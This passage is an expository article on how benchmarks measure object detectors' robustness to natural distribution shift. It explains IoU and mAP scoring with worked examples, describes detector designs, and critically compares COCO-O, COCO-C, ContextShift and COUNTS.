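# Object detectors under natural distribution shift: how benchmarks are built and what they show

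## Object detection and the assumption behind its usual test

Object detection, a branch of computer vision, means finding and naming the objects in an image. An image classifier gives one label to a whole picture, while an object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class name such as "dog" or "bus" and a confidence score. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) lists autonomous driving, medical imaging and video surveillance among the uses of one well-known detector. In all of these uses, the images a detector receives can differ from its training images, for example because there is snow on the road or the hospital has a new scanner, and accuracy often falls when they do.

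Researchers call such a difference a distribution shift, and they have built benchmarks, meaning public sets of test images with fixed scoring rules, to measure how much it harms detectors' performance. Their conclusions differ. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *COCO-O*, credit very large pre-trained models with "a great leap" in robustness, while Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *COUNTS*, report that large models and extensive pre-training help substantially on familiar data but still leave significant limitations on unfamiliar data. Judging between them requires some knowledge of what a detector's score measures and how people train detectors.

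### Boxes and scores

A bounding box is an upright rectangle drawn tightly around an object. Four numbers define it, such as the two coordinates of its centre, its width and its height. Human annotators draw the true boxes, and a detector's boxes count as right or wrong depending on how well they overlap the true ones. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together.

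If the true box around a dog is 100 pixels wide and 80 high, its area is 8,000 square pixels. If a detector outputs a box of the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, the two boxes share a region of 80 by 80 pixels, or 6,400 square pixels. Together they cover 8,000 + 8,000 − 6,400 = 9,600 square pixels, so the IoU is 6,400 / 9,600, or about 0.67. The IoU is 1 when the boxes match exactly and 0 when they don't overlap.

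Scoring a whole detector is harder, because it can miss objects, invent them, or find them with little confidence. The standard answer is average precision, which researchers compute separately for each class. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the true objects that it has found. Suppose the test images contain four dogs in all and the detector outputs five boxes with the label "dog". Ranked by confidence, with an IoU of at least 0.50 as the bar for a correct box, they look like this:

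| Rank | Confidence | IoU with a true dog | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.97 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.96 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 (a cat) | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.67 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0 (a rug) | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and code, hosts a near copy of the evaluation code for COCO, the standard detection dataset. That code turns such a list into one number as follows.

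1. It goes down the list in order of confidence. Each detection claims the unclaimed true box that it overlaps most, provided the IoU reaches the bar. A second box on the same dog has nothing left to claim and counts as an error.
2. It computes precision and recall at every rank, as in the table.
3. It replaces each precision with the highest precision at that rank or any lower one. The 0.67 at rank 3 becomes 0.75.
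4. It reads off the precision at 101 evenly spaced levels of recall (0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1), enters zero for any level that the detector never reached, and takes the mean.

In the example, precision is 1.00 at the 51 recall levels from 0 to 0.50 and 0.75 at the next 25. It counts as zero at the last 25 because the detector never found the fourth dog. The mean is (51 + 18.75) / 101 = 0.691. Researchers often multiply by 100, as the detection library Detectron2 does, and would report this as an average precision of 69.1.

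The confidence scores affect this number only through their order. Halving every score would leave it at 69.1, while moving the cat from rank 3 to rank 4, below the third correct dog, would raise it to 75.2. The rug at rank 5 does not lower the number because it comes after the last correct detection. Somebody who deploys a detector has to pick a confidence cut-off and accept every detection above it, so the errors they see can be rather different from what average precision suggests.

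Average precision also depends on the IoU threshold. At a threshold of 0.70, the displaced box at rank 4 fails and the average precision drops to 50.5. COCO's code repeats the calculation at ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The example scores 69.1 at the first four and 50.5 at the other six, for a mean of 57.9. Averaging this mean over all the classes gives the mean average precision (mAP), as Mao and colleagues use the term. Every class has equal weight, so the toaster class counts as much as the person class. The code leaves out any class with no true boxes in the test images, so scores on two test sets with different contents can be averages over different classes.

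Older work often used a single threshold of 0.50, the convention of the earlier PASCAL VOC dataset. Intel's *FPGA AI Suite* (2024), a user guide for running detectors on its chips, uses the name mAP for the single-threshold version and notes that averaging over ten thresholds rewards tighter boxes. The same five detections score 69.1 under one convention and 57.9 under the other, so comparing papers' scores requires knowing which convention each paper uses.

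### Inside a detector

Mao and colleagues divide a classic detector into three parts. The backbone turns the pixels into features, a coarser grid of numbers that describe what is where. In the detector from *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020), the backbone typically shrinks the image 32-fold in each direction, so a picture of 640 by 480 pixels becomes a grid of 20 by 15, with 2,048 numbers per cell. A small object may fill less than one cell. The neck combines feature grids of different resolutions, which helps with objects of different sizes. The head turns the combined features into boxes and class scores.

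Designs differ mostly in how the head arrives at its boxes, and four families come up again and again.

- Faster R-CNN works in two stages. In the version of Ren, He and colleagues (2015), in *Faster R-CNN*, a small network tries nine reference boxes (three sizes in three shapes) at every grid position and passes up to 300 promising regions to a second network, which classifies them and adjusts their edges.
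- RetinaNet, which *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) introduced, is a one-stage detector: it classifies and adjusts all the reference boxes directly, and because nearly all of them contain only background, its training rule shrinks the weight of easy examples.
- YOLO ("you only look once") is a long series of one-stage detectors whose designers have mostly aimed at speed.
- DETR, the detector of Carion and colleagues, uses a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) to output a fixed number of predictions at once, many of which simply mean "no object".

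The first three families typically produce several overlapping boxes for one object, so they need a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression, which deletes any box that overlaps too much with a more confident one. DETR does not need this step because its training pairs each true object with exactly one prediction. On COCO, DETR performed about as well as a well-tuned Faster R-CNN overall, but better on large objects and worse on small ones.

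### How people train one

Labelled boxes are expensive. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) reports more than 70,000 hours of paid work to annotate the dataset. Labels for whole images are cheaper, and ImageNet, a collection made for classification, already had over 14 million labelled images by then. Developers therefore usually train the backbone alone on a large general dataset (pre-training), then attach the neck and head, whose values start out random, and continue training on images with boxes (fine-tuning). Ren and colleagues described starting from an ImageNet model as standard practice in 2015, and Carion and colleagues also started from one when they built DETR five years later.

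Some developers add a step in between and pre-train the whole detector before fine-tuning it on the target task. This step doesn't always need human labels. *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020) describes UP-DETR, a variant of DETR whose developers trained it to locate randomly cropped image patches before fine-tuning it on detection tasks. Extra labelled boxes also help. When Ren and colleagues added COCO's images to their training data, their score on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set rose from 73.2 to 78.8 by that dataset's scoring convention. More recent zero-shot detectors skip fine-tuning on the target dataset. Their developers pre-train them on huge collections of images with text, and users then type in the names of the classes to look for.

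A finished detector has therefore learned from more than the dataset used in its final training step. Each training stage adds its own images, and some of these may resemble supposedly unfamiliar test images.

### COCO and the same-source assumption

COCO, short for Common Objects in Context, has been the standard dataset for general detectors for about a decade. Lin and colleagues collected 328,000 photographs, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They wanted cluttered everyday scenes instead of photographs of single objects, so they searched for pairs such as "dog + car". The images contain 7.7 labelled objects on average. They planned 91 classes and released 80, which became the standard set. Carion and colleagues used a version with 118,000 training images and 5,000 validation images. Researchers usually report scores on the validation images.

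To build COCO, Lin and colleagues divided one pool of photographs into training, validation and test sets. They removed near-duplicates and grouped images by photographer and date, so that a detector couldn't score well by memorising a training photograph and then being tested on a nearly identical one. This makes COCO a fair test of whether a detector has learned something general about photographs like those in COCO, but drawing every set from one pool also ensures that the test images resemble the training images.

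Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) state the assumption behind the usual test formally in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They write *P*<sub>tr</sub>(*X*, *Y*) for the probability distribution that produces the training data, where *X* is an input and *Y* the right answer, and *P*<sub>te</sub>(*X*, *Y*) for the one that produces the test data. Ordinary training minimizes average error on the training examples, which works well if *P*<sub>tr</sub> = *P*<sub>te</sub>. This is called the IID ("independent and identically distributed") assumption. Test data that satisfy it are in-distribution (ID), though some papers, including the one by Li and colleagues, write IID for this too. Test data from a different distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2025), in *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery*,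 note that developers typically design detectors under the IID assumption.

When the assumption fails, a high COCO score does not guarantee good performance. The score estimates average performance on the distribution the test images came from. More test images from that distribution make the estimate more precise but add no information about performance on other distributions. The training procedure also does nothing to make a model rely on clues that hold everywhere rather than clues that hold only in the training images.

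A toy problem in the survey by Yu and colleagues illustrates this. A model has to predict a number *y* from two clues. The first is a cause of *y*, and *y* equals this cause plus noise whose standard deviation *E* varies from place to place. The second is a by-product, which equals *y* plus noise of standard deviation 1 everywhere. If all the training and test data come from a place where *E* is 3, the best model puts 90% of its weight on the by-product and has a mean squared error of 0.9, while a model that uses only the cause has an error of 9. Without retraining, in a place where *E* is 0.1, the by-product model has an error of 0.81 and the cause-only model has an error of 0.01. Someone choosing between them by test error in the first place would therefore pick the model that does 81 times worse in the second, and more test data from the first place would not reveal the problem.

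A detector can score much lower on shifted images than on its usual test set. Mao and colleagues tested a Faster R-CNN that scored 37.4 mAP on COCO and found that it scored only 16.4 on COCO-O, which has the same 80 classes in sketches, cartoons, bad weather and other conditions. They also found that older detectors with higher COCO scores tended to have higher COCO-O scores, so the usual test is of some use as a guide to performance under these shifts. But this relationship is an empirical pattern that could only be found by using a second test set.

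A drop in score isn't always due to the shift, either. Lin and colleagues tested an older type of detector trained on PASCAL VOC, which scored 29.6 on PASCAL VOC but only 16.9 on COCO. The same type of detector trained on COCO scored just 19.1 on COCO, which suggests that most of the drop came from COCO's images being harder for detectors regardless of their training data.

### Finding the familiar and flagging the unknown

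The abbreviation OOD appears in two lines of research that require nearly opposite behaviour. If a detector trained on COCO receives a photograph of a dog in a snowstorm, half hidden and grey, it should still draw a box around the animal and label it correctly, because "dog" is one of its 80 classes. This is OOD generalisation, which means doing the ordinary task well on data from a different source. If the photograph instead shows a pangolin, which is not among the 80 classes, the best a system can do is signal that the animal is unknown instead of calling it a bear. This is OOD detection, where "detection" means spotting unfamiliar inputs rather than drawing boxes.

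*OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical-imaging benchmarks for OOD detection, distinguishes covariate shifts from semantic shifts. A covariate shift changes how the input looks but not the kind of content it shows, as when smoke clouds the view during surgery. A semantic shift introduces a new kind of content. The snowstorm is a covariate shift, and the pangolin is a semantic shift.

A test of generalisation needs images that contain the known classes, because otherwise there would be nothing to score, while a test of OOD detection for object detectors is supposed to use images that contain none of them. That is hard to ensure, and *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) reports that the supposedly unknown images in the existing benchmark contained known classes, some of them unlabelled. The scoring also differs. Under mAP, calling the pangolin a bear is an error, but a detector gets no credit for either ignoring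 the pangolin or flagging it as unfamiliar. Even if it is sensible to flag the snowstorm picture as unfamiliar, a detector that does so and outputs no box has missed the dog.

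## What counts as a natural distribution shift

Test images can differ from training images in appearance (because of snow, for example), in how often each class appears, in how annotators drew the boxes, or in which objects appear in which surroundings. Yu and colleagues use "distribution shift" for every case in which *P*<sub>tr</sub>(*X*, *Y*) ≠ *P*<sub>te</sub>(*X*, *Y*), which covers all of these differences even though they harm a detector in different ways.

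### Kinds of shift

To separate them, it helps to write the joint distribution as a product, which is possible in two ways:

*P*(*X*, *Y*) = *P*(*X*) · *P*(*Y* | *X*) = *P*(*Y*) · *P*(*X* | *Y*)

In detection, *X* is an image and *Y* is the complete list of its true boxes and classes. *P*(*X*) describes how likely each image is, and *P*(*Y* | *X*) describes how an annotator would label a given image. *P*(*Y*) describes how common each arrangement of objects is, and *P*(*X* | *Y*) describes what images with a given arrangement look like.

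In a covariate shift, *P*(*X*) changes but *P*(*Y* | *X*) stays the same. The dog in the snowstorm is an example, since an annotator would still box it and label it "dog".

In a label shift, *P*(*Y*) changes and *P*(*X* | *Y*) stays the same. Suppose a developer moves a traffic detector from a city full of bicycles to one with few, and the streets otherwise look alike. In the first city, the test images contain 100 bicycles. The detector finds 80 of them and mistakes 20 railings for bicycles, so its precision for bicycles is 80/100 = 0.80. In the second city, the same number of images contain 10 bicycles and just as many railings as before. The detector finds 8 bicycles and makes the same 20 mistakes, so its precision falls to 8/28, or about 0.29, even though its behavior on each bicycle and railing hasn't changed. Weighting classes equally in mAP doesn't prevent this, because the fall happens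 within the bicycle class. For detectors, *P*(*Y*) also covers the number, size and position of objects, so a move from close-ups to distant views can be a label shift even if class frequencies stay constant.

A change in labelling rules changes *P*(*Y* | *X*). For example, if a pedestrian's lower half is behind a parked car, one dataset's annotators might box only the visible half, while another's might estimate where the feet are and box the whole body. A detector that has learned the first rule perfectly gets an IoU of 0.50 under the second, which passes the loosest of COCO's ten thresholds and fails the other nine. Better handling of snow or blur would not help, because the image is the same in both cases.

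A spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the input and the right answer that holds in the training data but not everywhere. Suppose most cats in the training images are indoors and most dogs are outdoors, while the test images show cats on lawns and dogs on sofas. The classes are as frequent as before and each animal looks the same, but the pairing of animal and background has reversed, so a detector that relies on the background rather than the animal's shape will do badly. Yu and colleagues describe such cases by dividing the input into invariant features, which have a stable relationship with the answer, and spurious ones, which don't. Datasets built around such correlations are usually scored by performance on the worst group (here, perhaps, cats outdoors), whereas datasets that hold out a whole setting, such as sketches, are usually scored by average performance.

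These categories overlap. A clear photograph mostly determines which boxes are correct, so *P*(*Y* | *X*) barely changes unless the labelling rule does. The cats on lawns and the rarer bicycles are therefore both covariate shifts in the strict sense. This is probably one reason researchers tend to sort image datasets by the cause of the shift instead. Yu and colleagues list changes in image style, background, location or viewpoint, image quality and demographic group, and note that most datasets cover only one of these.

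A dataset built around one kind of shift can still contain several. In COCO-O's weather images, rainy nights are also dark, and snow hides parts of bicycles. COCO-O also has fewer labelled objects per image than COCO. It has 26,624 boxes on 6,782 images, or 3.9 per image against COCO's 7.7, and its tattoo images have only 1.6. Mao and colleagues noticed that COCO-O has about 5% more single-object images than COCO. They deleted some of these at random and found that the scores of two detectors barely changed. This suggests that the extra single-object images matter little, but the rest of the gap in object numbers, or the different class frequencies, could still affect scores. A low score on tattoos therefore has several causes, of which the drawing style is presumably the largest.

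### Computed corruptions

One way to avoid such bundles is to corrupt ordinary test photographs by computer. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) did this to COCO's validation images and called the result COCO-C. They adapted 15 corruptions from an earlier benchmark for image classifiers, in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as pixelation. Each corruption has five strengths, and a detector's score is its mean average precision, averaged over all 75 combinations. Detectors may not be trained on any of the 15, but four other corruptions are available for tuning. A standard Faster R-CNN scored 36.3 on the clean images and 18.2 on the corrupted ones.

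This design isolates the effect of the corruption. Each corrupted photograph contains the same objects in the same places as the original, with the same true boxes, so the loss in accuracy cannot come from rarer classes, smaller objects or different annotators. Researchers can also use the five strengths to measure how quickly a detector fails as the corruption increases. But the strengths have no natural scale, and the mean over the 75 combinations gives strong noise the same weight as light fog, regardless of how often a real camera would produce either.

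Mao and colleagues argue that it is hard to change an object's pose or shape through synthesis, and that synthesis leaves noise and artefacts that make images less natural. No standard filter can turn a photographed dog into an origami dog or make it curl up asleep. Even a snow filter only alters the pixels of the finished photograph, so it doesn't bury a bicycle's wheels as real snow can.

Michaelis and colleagues wrote that better performance on their synthetic corruptions corresponds to greater robustness to real rain, snow and fog. In one test, they used BDD100K, a collection of driving videos, training detectors on clear or daytime scenes and testing them on rain, snow and night. Another test used Foggy Cityscapes, which they listed under "natural distortions" although it consists of street photographs with computed fog. If scores on Foggy Cityscapes agreed with scores on COCO-C, that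 would only show agreement between two kinds of synthetic image.

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) makes the broader claim that synthetic corruptions can serve as a proxy for real-world shifts. Its evidence comes from semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel, where it also tests models on real images of bad conditions. The study tested its 61 object detectors only on synthetic corruptions. Their scores under corruption had a strong positive correlation with their ordinary scores. Mao and colleagues likewise found that COCO-C scores rise with COCO scores more clearly than COCO-O scores do. A corruption test may therefore add little to COCO's own ranking of detectors. It can show which disturbances hurt a given detector, but it is weak evidence of how that detector will handle paintings or unusual poses.

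### Measuring the distance between two sets of images

Mao and colleagues also argue that COCO-O lies further from COCO than COCO-C does, and they support this with the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), a measure that researchers developed for judging computer-generated images. An image classifier called Inception, which learned from ImageNet's photographs, turns each image into a list of features, normally 2,048 numbers. The calculation then summarises each set of images by the mean *μ* of its features and their covariance matrix *Σ*, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together:

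FID = ‖*μ*<sub>1</sub> − *μ*<sub>2</sub>‖<sup>2</sup> + Tr(*Σ*<sub>1</sub> + *Σ*<sub>2</sub> − 2(*Σ*<sub>1</sub>*Σ*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>1/2</sup>)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The FID is 0 if the two sets have the same means and covariances, and has no upper limit. Mao and colleagues report the FID for six test sets, along with the share of its usual score that a detector loses on each. The first four test sets belong to the smaller PASCAL VOC task.

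| Test set | Classes | FID | Loss of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD-CV | 10 | 91 | 26.6% |
| Watercolor2k | 6 | 113 | 39.1% |
| Comic2k | 6 | 147 | 71.5% |
| Clipart1k | 20 | 148 | 59.8% |
| COCO-C | 80 | 41 | 49.8% |
| COCO-O | 80 | 132 | 55.7% |

The gap between 132 and 41 is good evidence that COCO-O's images, taken as a set, differ more from COCO's than COCO-C's do, at least as this classifier represents them. The formula squares distances, so the distances themselves are the square roots, 11.5 and 6.4. By this measure COCO-O is about 1.8 times as far from COCO as COCO-C is, not three times.

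Some of the gap may also come from differences in content rather than style. COCO-C reuses COCO's photographs, while COCO-O shows different scenes. Even a new set of ordinary photographs would have an FID above zero if it contained, say, more kitchens and fewer streets than COCO. But if annotators relabelled COCO's images under a new rule, the FID would be exactly 0, because the calculation doesn't use the labels.

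FID is also a poor predictor of how much a detector's score will drop. COCO-C has by far the lowest FID in the table, yet a detector loses more of its score on it than on Watercolor2k or OOD-CV. Comic2k and Clipart1k have almost the same FID, but the losses are 71.5% and 59.8%. The sets involve different classes, so their losses are only loosely comparable, and those with 1,000 or 2,000 images are too small to estimate well the large covariance matrix that FID uses. A plausible explanation for COCO-C is that noise and blur destroy the fine detail a detector needs to find and outline objects, without much changing the overall impression of the scene.

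### Edited images

Editing a photograph falls between damaging it and collecting a new one. It keeps the object's real pixels but changes something meaningful around them. Researchers can therefore test directly for a spurious correlation. For example, they can cut out a dog, place it on a sofa, and check whether the detector still finds it.

Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, did this on a large scale with 4,952 of COCO's validation images. In some edits they rotated, resized or moved one object within its own photograph and filled the hole with generated background. In others they replaced the background with a plain colour, a gradient, smooth noise or a real photograph from the scene collection Places365. They count all these edits as changes of context, though this is debatable for rotation, since turning a dog upside down also changes how the dog itself looks.

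For the real backgrounds, they needed a measure of how well an object *o* fits a type of scene *p*. They ran a detector over about 1.8 million Places365 images and computed the normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(*o*, *p*) = log[*P*(*o*, *p*) / (*P*(*o*) *P*(*p*))] / −log *P*(*o*, *p*)

The score is positive if the object and the scene occur together more often than chance would predict, about 0 if they are independent, and negative if they occur together less often. Pizza scores +0.87 with pizzerias, about 0 with indoor pubs and −0.18 with Zen gardens. Each object then appeared on 30 backgrounds, from poor fits to good ones.

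The study tested five detectors: Faster R-CNN, the recent one-stage YOLO26M, and three models related to DETR. On COCO-O, all five lose nearly the same share of their score, between 49.6% and 50.8%. On the edited images, the increase in missed objects per image ranges from 23.5% to 71.8%.

| Detector | Increase in missed objects | Average precision kept |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO26M | 23.5% | 92% |
| Deformable DETR | 27.1% | 75% |
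| RF-DETR | 51.4% | 75% |
| D-FINE | 57.0% | 79% |
| Faster R-CNN | 71.8% | 78% |

Zlotnikov and colleagues conclude that detectors which look equally robust on COCO-O differ a lot in how much they depend on context. The results support a weaker version of this claim. Each percentage is the increase in missed objects relative to the detector's own misses on clean images, at a confidence cut-off of 0.25. Five more misses are therefore a 50% increase for a detector that started with 10, but a 12.5% increase for one that started with 40. The comparison also switches from mAP on COCO-O to missed objects on the edited images. The last column is more comparable with the COCO-O results because it gives the share of average precision (at an IoU threshold of 0.50) that each detector keeps across the new backgrounds. By this measure, YOLO26M still stands out, but the other four are close together,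 and Deformable DETR does no better than Faster R-CNN despite its small increase in misses.

Their finding about how detectors fail seems more solid. Detectors mostly failed by producing no box for the object, while false alarms stayed level or fell. On the worst-fitting fifth of backgrounds, the share of objects with any well-placed box, even one with very low confidence, fell by 22.5%. The confidence of the remaining boxes fell by only 3.3%, so lowering the confidence cut-off would recover only some of the missing objects.

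Detectors may be reacting to the editing itself. Zlotnikov and colleagues tried five ways of blending objects into backgrounds, from crude pasting to heavy smoothing. The size of the loss varied, but detectors did best at middling NPMI values with all five. They also ranked objects in unedited COCO photographs by how well they fitted their scenes. Compared with the middle fifth, average precision was 23% to 35% lower for the worst-fitting fifth and 6% to 14% lower for the best-fitting fifth. Editing cannot explain these differences, but objects in odd places may also be smaller or partly hidden, which could make them harder to detect. In the edited images, even the best-fitting backgrounds reduced the share of objects with a well-placed box by 9.9%. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that pasted objects don't match their backgrounds in finer details of lighting, scale or layout. If so, part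 of the loss comes from the editing rather than from the unfamiliar setting.

### Borderline cases

A distribution shift is a difference between two collections of images, so a single image cannot be a shift. Whether an image reflects a shift depends on whether similar images are more common in the test set than in the training set, whether a detector would still struggle with it after training on many similar images, and whether the annotators of both sets would draw the same boxes around its objects.

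A small plane in an ordinary sky is a hard example rather than a distribution shift. Planes are one of COCO's classes and are usually in the sky, but a plane that covers less than 32 by 32 pixels gives a detector few pixels to identify it from. When Zlotnikov and colleagues shrank objects within the objects' original photographs, misses roughly doubled on average. Pointing the detector at a distant runway, where every plane is tiny, does create a shift because the distribution of box sizes changes, even though each picture could have come from COCO.

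Crowds in which people hide one another are a similar case. COCO already contains cluttered scenes, and Mao and colleagues chose not to make occlusion or small size a separate domain in COCO-O, though both occur within its six domains. A test set of only crowds would be a shift towards harder examples, and measuring how much of the drop in performance comes from difficulty alone would require a detector trained on crowds. Labelling rules for crowds may also differ between datasets. One team of annotators might box every visible head while another draws a single box around the whole group, so a detector trained under one rule and tested under the other would face a slightly different task.

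Whether a cartoon dog is a case of covariate shift depends on what the label "dog" is meant to include. Mao and colleagues hold that the anime characters in their images should count as people. Under that rule, a cartoon dog is a dog in an unfamiliar style, which makes cartoons a clear case of covariate shift. But a car should not brake for a dog painted on the side of a van, so a test that counts painted dogs as correct detections tests a different task from the one the car's detector needs to perform.

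A rendered image of a rainy street is a distribution shift for a detector trained on real, dry streets, but by the usual definition it isn't a natural one, because a computer produced the rain. Simulated weather doesn't count as natural even when it is realistic. Foggy Cityscapes, for example, carefully simulates fog at three densities, with attenuation coefficients of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre. In the standard model of fog, the thickest lets through about 14% of the light from a car 100 metres away. If the whole street is rendered, the buildings and cars are unfamiliar to the detector too, and only a comparison with the same street rendered dry would isolate the effect of the rain.

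Mao and colleagues count COCO-O's cartoons as natural images, even though they include 3D animation, which is rendered. This is inconsistent with excluding rendered streets. The best defence is that people make and watch animated films, so a detector may have to work on them, whereas a rendered street normally substitutes for a real photograph. On this reading, test images are "natural" if they are the kind a detector will be used on, so a rendered street would qualify for a detector that analyses video games.

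## How benchmarks control what differs between training and test images

Real images rarely differ in only one respect, and a benchmark designer can't add snow to a real street without changing other things too. Designers can keep some of these other differences small by choosing which images to use for training and which for testing. There are four common ways to do this. Mao and colleagues collected a new test set, COCO-O, for detectors that already existed. Li and colleagues sorted one large collection, COUNTS, into domains, which are groups of images that share a setting or style, and kept some domains out of training. Al-Emadi and colleagues created RWDS ("Real-World Distribution Shifts") by dividing satellite images along boundaries that exist outside any dataset, such as those between climate zones. Other researchers train on one existing dataset and test on another.

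| Design | Example | What stays the same | What else can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New test set | COCO-O | The trained detector, the class list | Source of the images, annotators, mix of objects |
| Held-out domains | COUNTS | The pool of source datasets, the class list, the procedure for drawing test boxes | Mix and size of objects |
| Real boundary | RWDS | The source of the satellite images, the class list | Class frequencies, amount of training data |
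| Separate datasets | Driving and pedestrian datasets | Often only the classes that the datasets share | Cameras, places, labelling rules |

### A new test set for existing detectors

COCO-O has the same 80 classes as COCO, so anyone with a detector trained on COCO can run it on COCO-O's images and score it with COCO's own code. Mao and colleagues tested more than 100 detectors, many with weights that other teams had already released.

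The six domains were chosen according to how much of an object's colour, texture and shape remains visible. Most of the ideas came from ImageNet-R, an earlier test set for image classifiers. The table lists the domains from most detail to least.

| Domain | Contents | Images | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Real scenes in rain, snow or fog | 961 | 4,509 |
| Painting | Mostly watercolours | 954 | 4,879 |
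| Handmake | Origami, toys, sculptures | 961 | 3,266 |
| Cartoon | 2D and 3D animation | 1,996 | 8,774 |
| Tattoo | Drawings on skin, some only in black | 918 | 1,489 |
| Sketch | Line drawings without colour or texture | 992 | 3,707 |

The 6,782 images in COCO-O came from internet searches that combined a domain with a class, such as "cartoon + dog". Most results showed a single dog in the middle of the picture, so further queries added more classes, as in "cartoon + dog + car". COCO's creators had used the same method to get cluttered scenes. The sketch queries cover the 80 classes one at a time and then combinations such as person, chair and dining table, or laptop, mouse and keyboard. The queries for the other domains are the same, except that the domain name replaces "sketch".

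This gives some control over content. All six domains started from the same requests, which mostly combine things that also appear together in ordinary photographs, so COCO-O should change how objects look more than which objects appear together. But the control applies only to the queries, and the retrieved images can still differ. The query "fog + bowl + tv" returned so few images that Mao and colleagues had to try several search engines. People don't often photograph bowls and televisions in fog, so the weather images probably lean towards outdoor classes.

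COCO-O limits the number of images per search query to keep the classes balanced. This helps give every class enough test images, but COCO itself is far from balanced, with many more people than toasters, so balancing the test set adds a label shift to the change in style. The search engines may have introduced another bias. If an engine uses image recognition to find cartoon dogs, it will tend to return ones that software can already recognise, making COCO-O somewhat easier than a random sample of cartoons.

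The annotation is the least documented part of the benchmark. Mao and colleagues don't say who drew the 26,624 boxes or how anyone checked them. If the annotators treated, say, a half-drawn chair differently from how COCO's annotators would have, some of the measured drop in performance comes from the difference in labelling. Such a difference is hard to rule out for any test set that a different team labels years later.

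COCO-O does not restrict how detectors are trained. Two detectors with different COCO-O scores may also differ in architecture, training time and pre-training data, and one of them may have been pre-trained on thousands of cartoons. Most domains contain around 1,000 images, so COCO-O is also too small to train a detector from the usual initial weights on five domains and test it on the sixth.

### Whole domains held out of training

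Li and colleagues designed COUNTS to be large enough for training as well as testing. Its 35 object classes include people, cars, drums and goggles, and most of its 14 domains are settings such as streets, lawns or open water.

1. They screened more than 5 million images from seven public datasets with captions, among them Open Images, Visual Genome, Flickr30K and GranD, for pictures that fitted one of the domains.
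2. Two people independently assigned a domain to each selected image. An image stayed in the collection only if both chose the same one.
3. Within each domain, they set aside a random 10% of the images for validation and testing.
4. Annotators drew new boxes on these reserved images, about 23,000 in all, with two people labelling and verifying each object. The training images kept the boxes they came with, some of which software had drawn.

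COUNTS supports two benchmarks. One tests whether multimodal language models can connect words to regions of an image. The other, O(OD)2 (short for "OOD in Object Detection"), tests detectors. It trains them on eight domains and reserves the other six for testing.

| Training domain | Images | Test-only domain | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor | 82,719 | Dim | 26,181 |
| Tree | 45,573 | Sky | 16,771 |
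| Street | 22,474 | Grass | 14,620 |
| Road | 12,637 | Water | 8,915 |
| Painting | 4,167 | Occlusion | 4,215 |
| Snow | 3,321 | Handmade | 2,150 |
| Sand | 1,788 | | |
| Mountain | 1,452 | | |

Li and colleagues chose six test domains instead of one partly because a developer can tune a detector, deliberately or not, to a single known target. They picked these six for variety. For example, the sky images have unusual angles and light, the water images have reflections, and the occlusion images have hidden objects.

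This design gives much more control over training than COCO-O does. Every detector in O(OD)2 can learn from the same images with the same boxes, so a difference between two scores is more likely to come from the detectors themselves. A researcher can also move a domain between the training and test sets and retrain, which would show whether 26,000 dim training images help on dim test images.

However, the control covers only the final stage of training. In their comparison of architectures, Li and colleagues started every detector from a model pre-trained on ImageNet. A detector pre-trained on COCO may have trained on some of COUNTS's test images, because four of the benchmark's seven source datasets (Visual Genome, RefCOCO and RefCOCO's two variants) contain photographs from COCO.

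#### What one label per image leaves in

The larger problem is that each image has exactly one domain label, while most photographs fit several. Li and colleagues define "tree" images as having trees or other tall vegetation in the background, and "grass" images as having low vegetation. A photograph of a dog in a park usually has both. If both annotators decide that the trees dominate, the photograph goes into the training set as a tree image, even though it also shows grass. Tree is the second-largest training domain, so a detector in O(OD)2 has probably been trained on many images containing grass before it is tested on the grass domain. Much the same applies to sky, which is visible in most street and mountain photographs, and to occlusion, since people in a busy street hide one another.

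Requiring two annotators to agree removes some mixed images, because people disagree about those most often. But two people can easily agree that an image mainly shows trees even if it also contains grass. Another drawback is that the filter favours typical examples of each domain over the mixed scenes a detector would meet in use.

Holding out images labeled "grass" doesn't remove all grass from training, because images with other labels can still show it. O(OD)2 therefore probably understates how badly a detector would do in surroundings that never appeared in its training images. If annotators marked every domain that applies to an image, researchers could drop every training image that shows grass. That would take more work and leave fewer training images, and doing the same for sky might leave very few outdoor ones.

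The handmade domain is probably less affected by this, but what it tests is unclear. Li and colleagues describe it once as a test of artistic renditions or sketches, but elsewhere define it as handcrafted objects such as plastic or plush toys. Paintings, which are also artistic renditions, are in the training set.

#### Unequal domains and rare classes

Indoor images make up about 48% of the training domains, and indoor and tree images together make up 74%. O(OD)2 therefore mostly measures how well detectors transfer from rooms and wooded places to the six test domains. Mountain images are under 1% of the total, so they can't contribute much.

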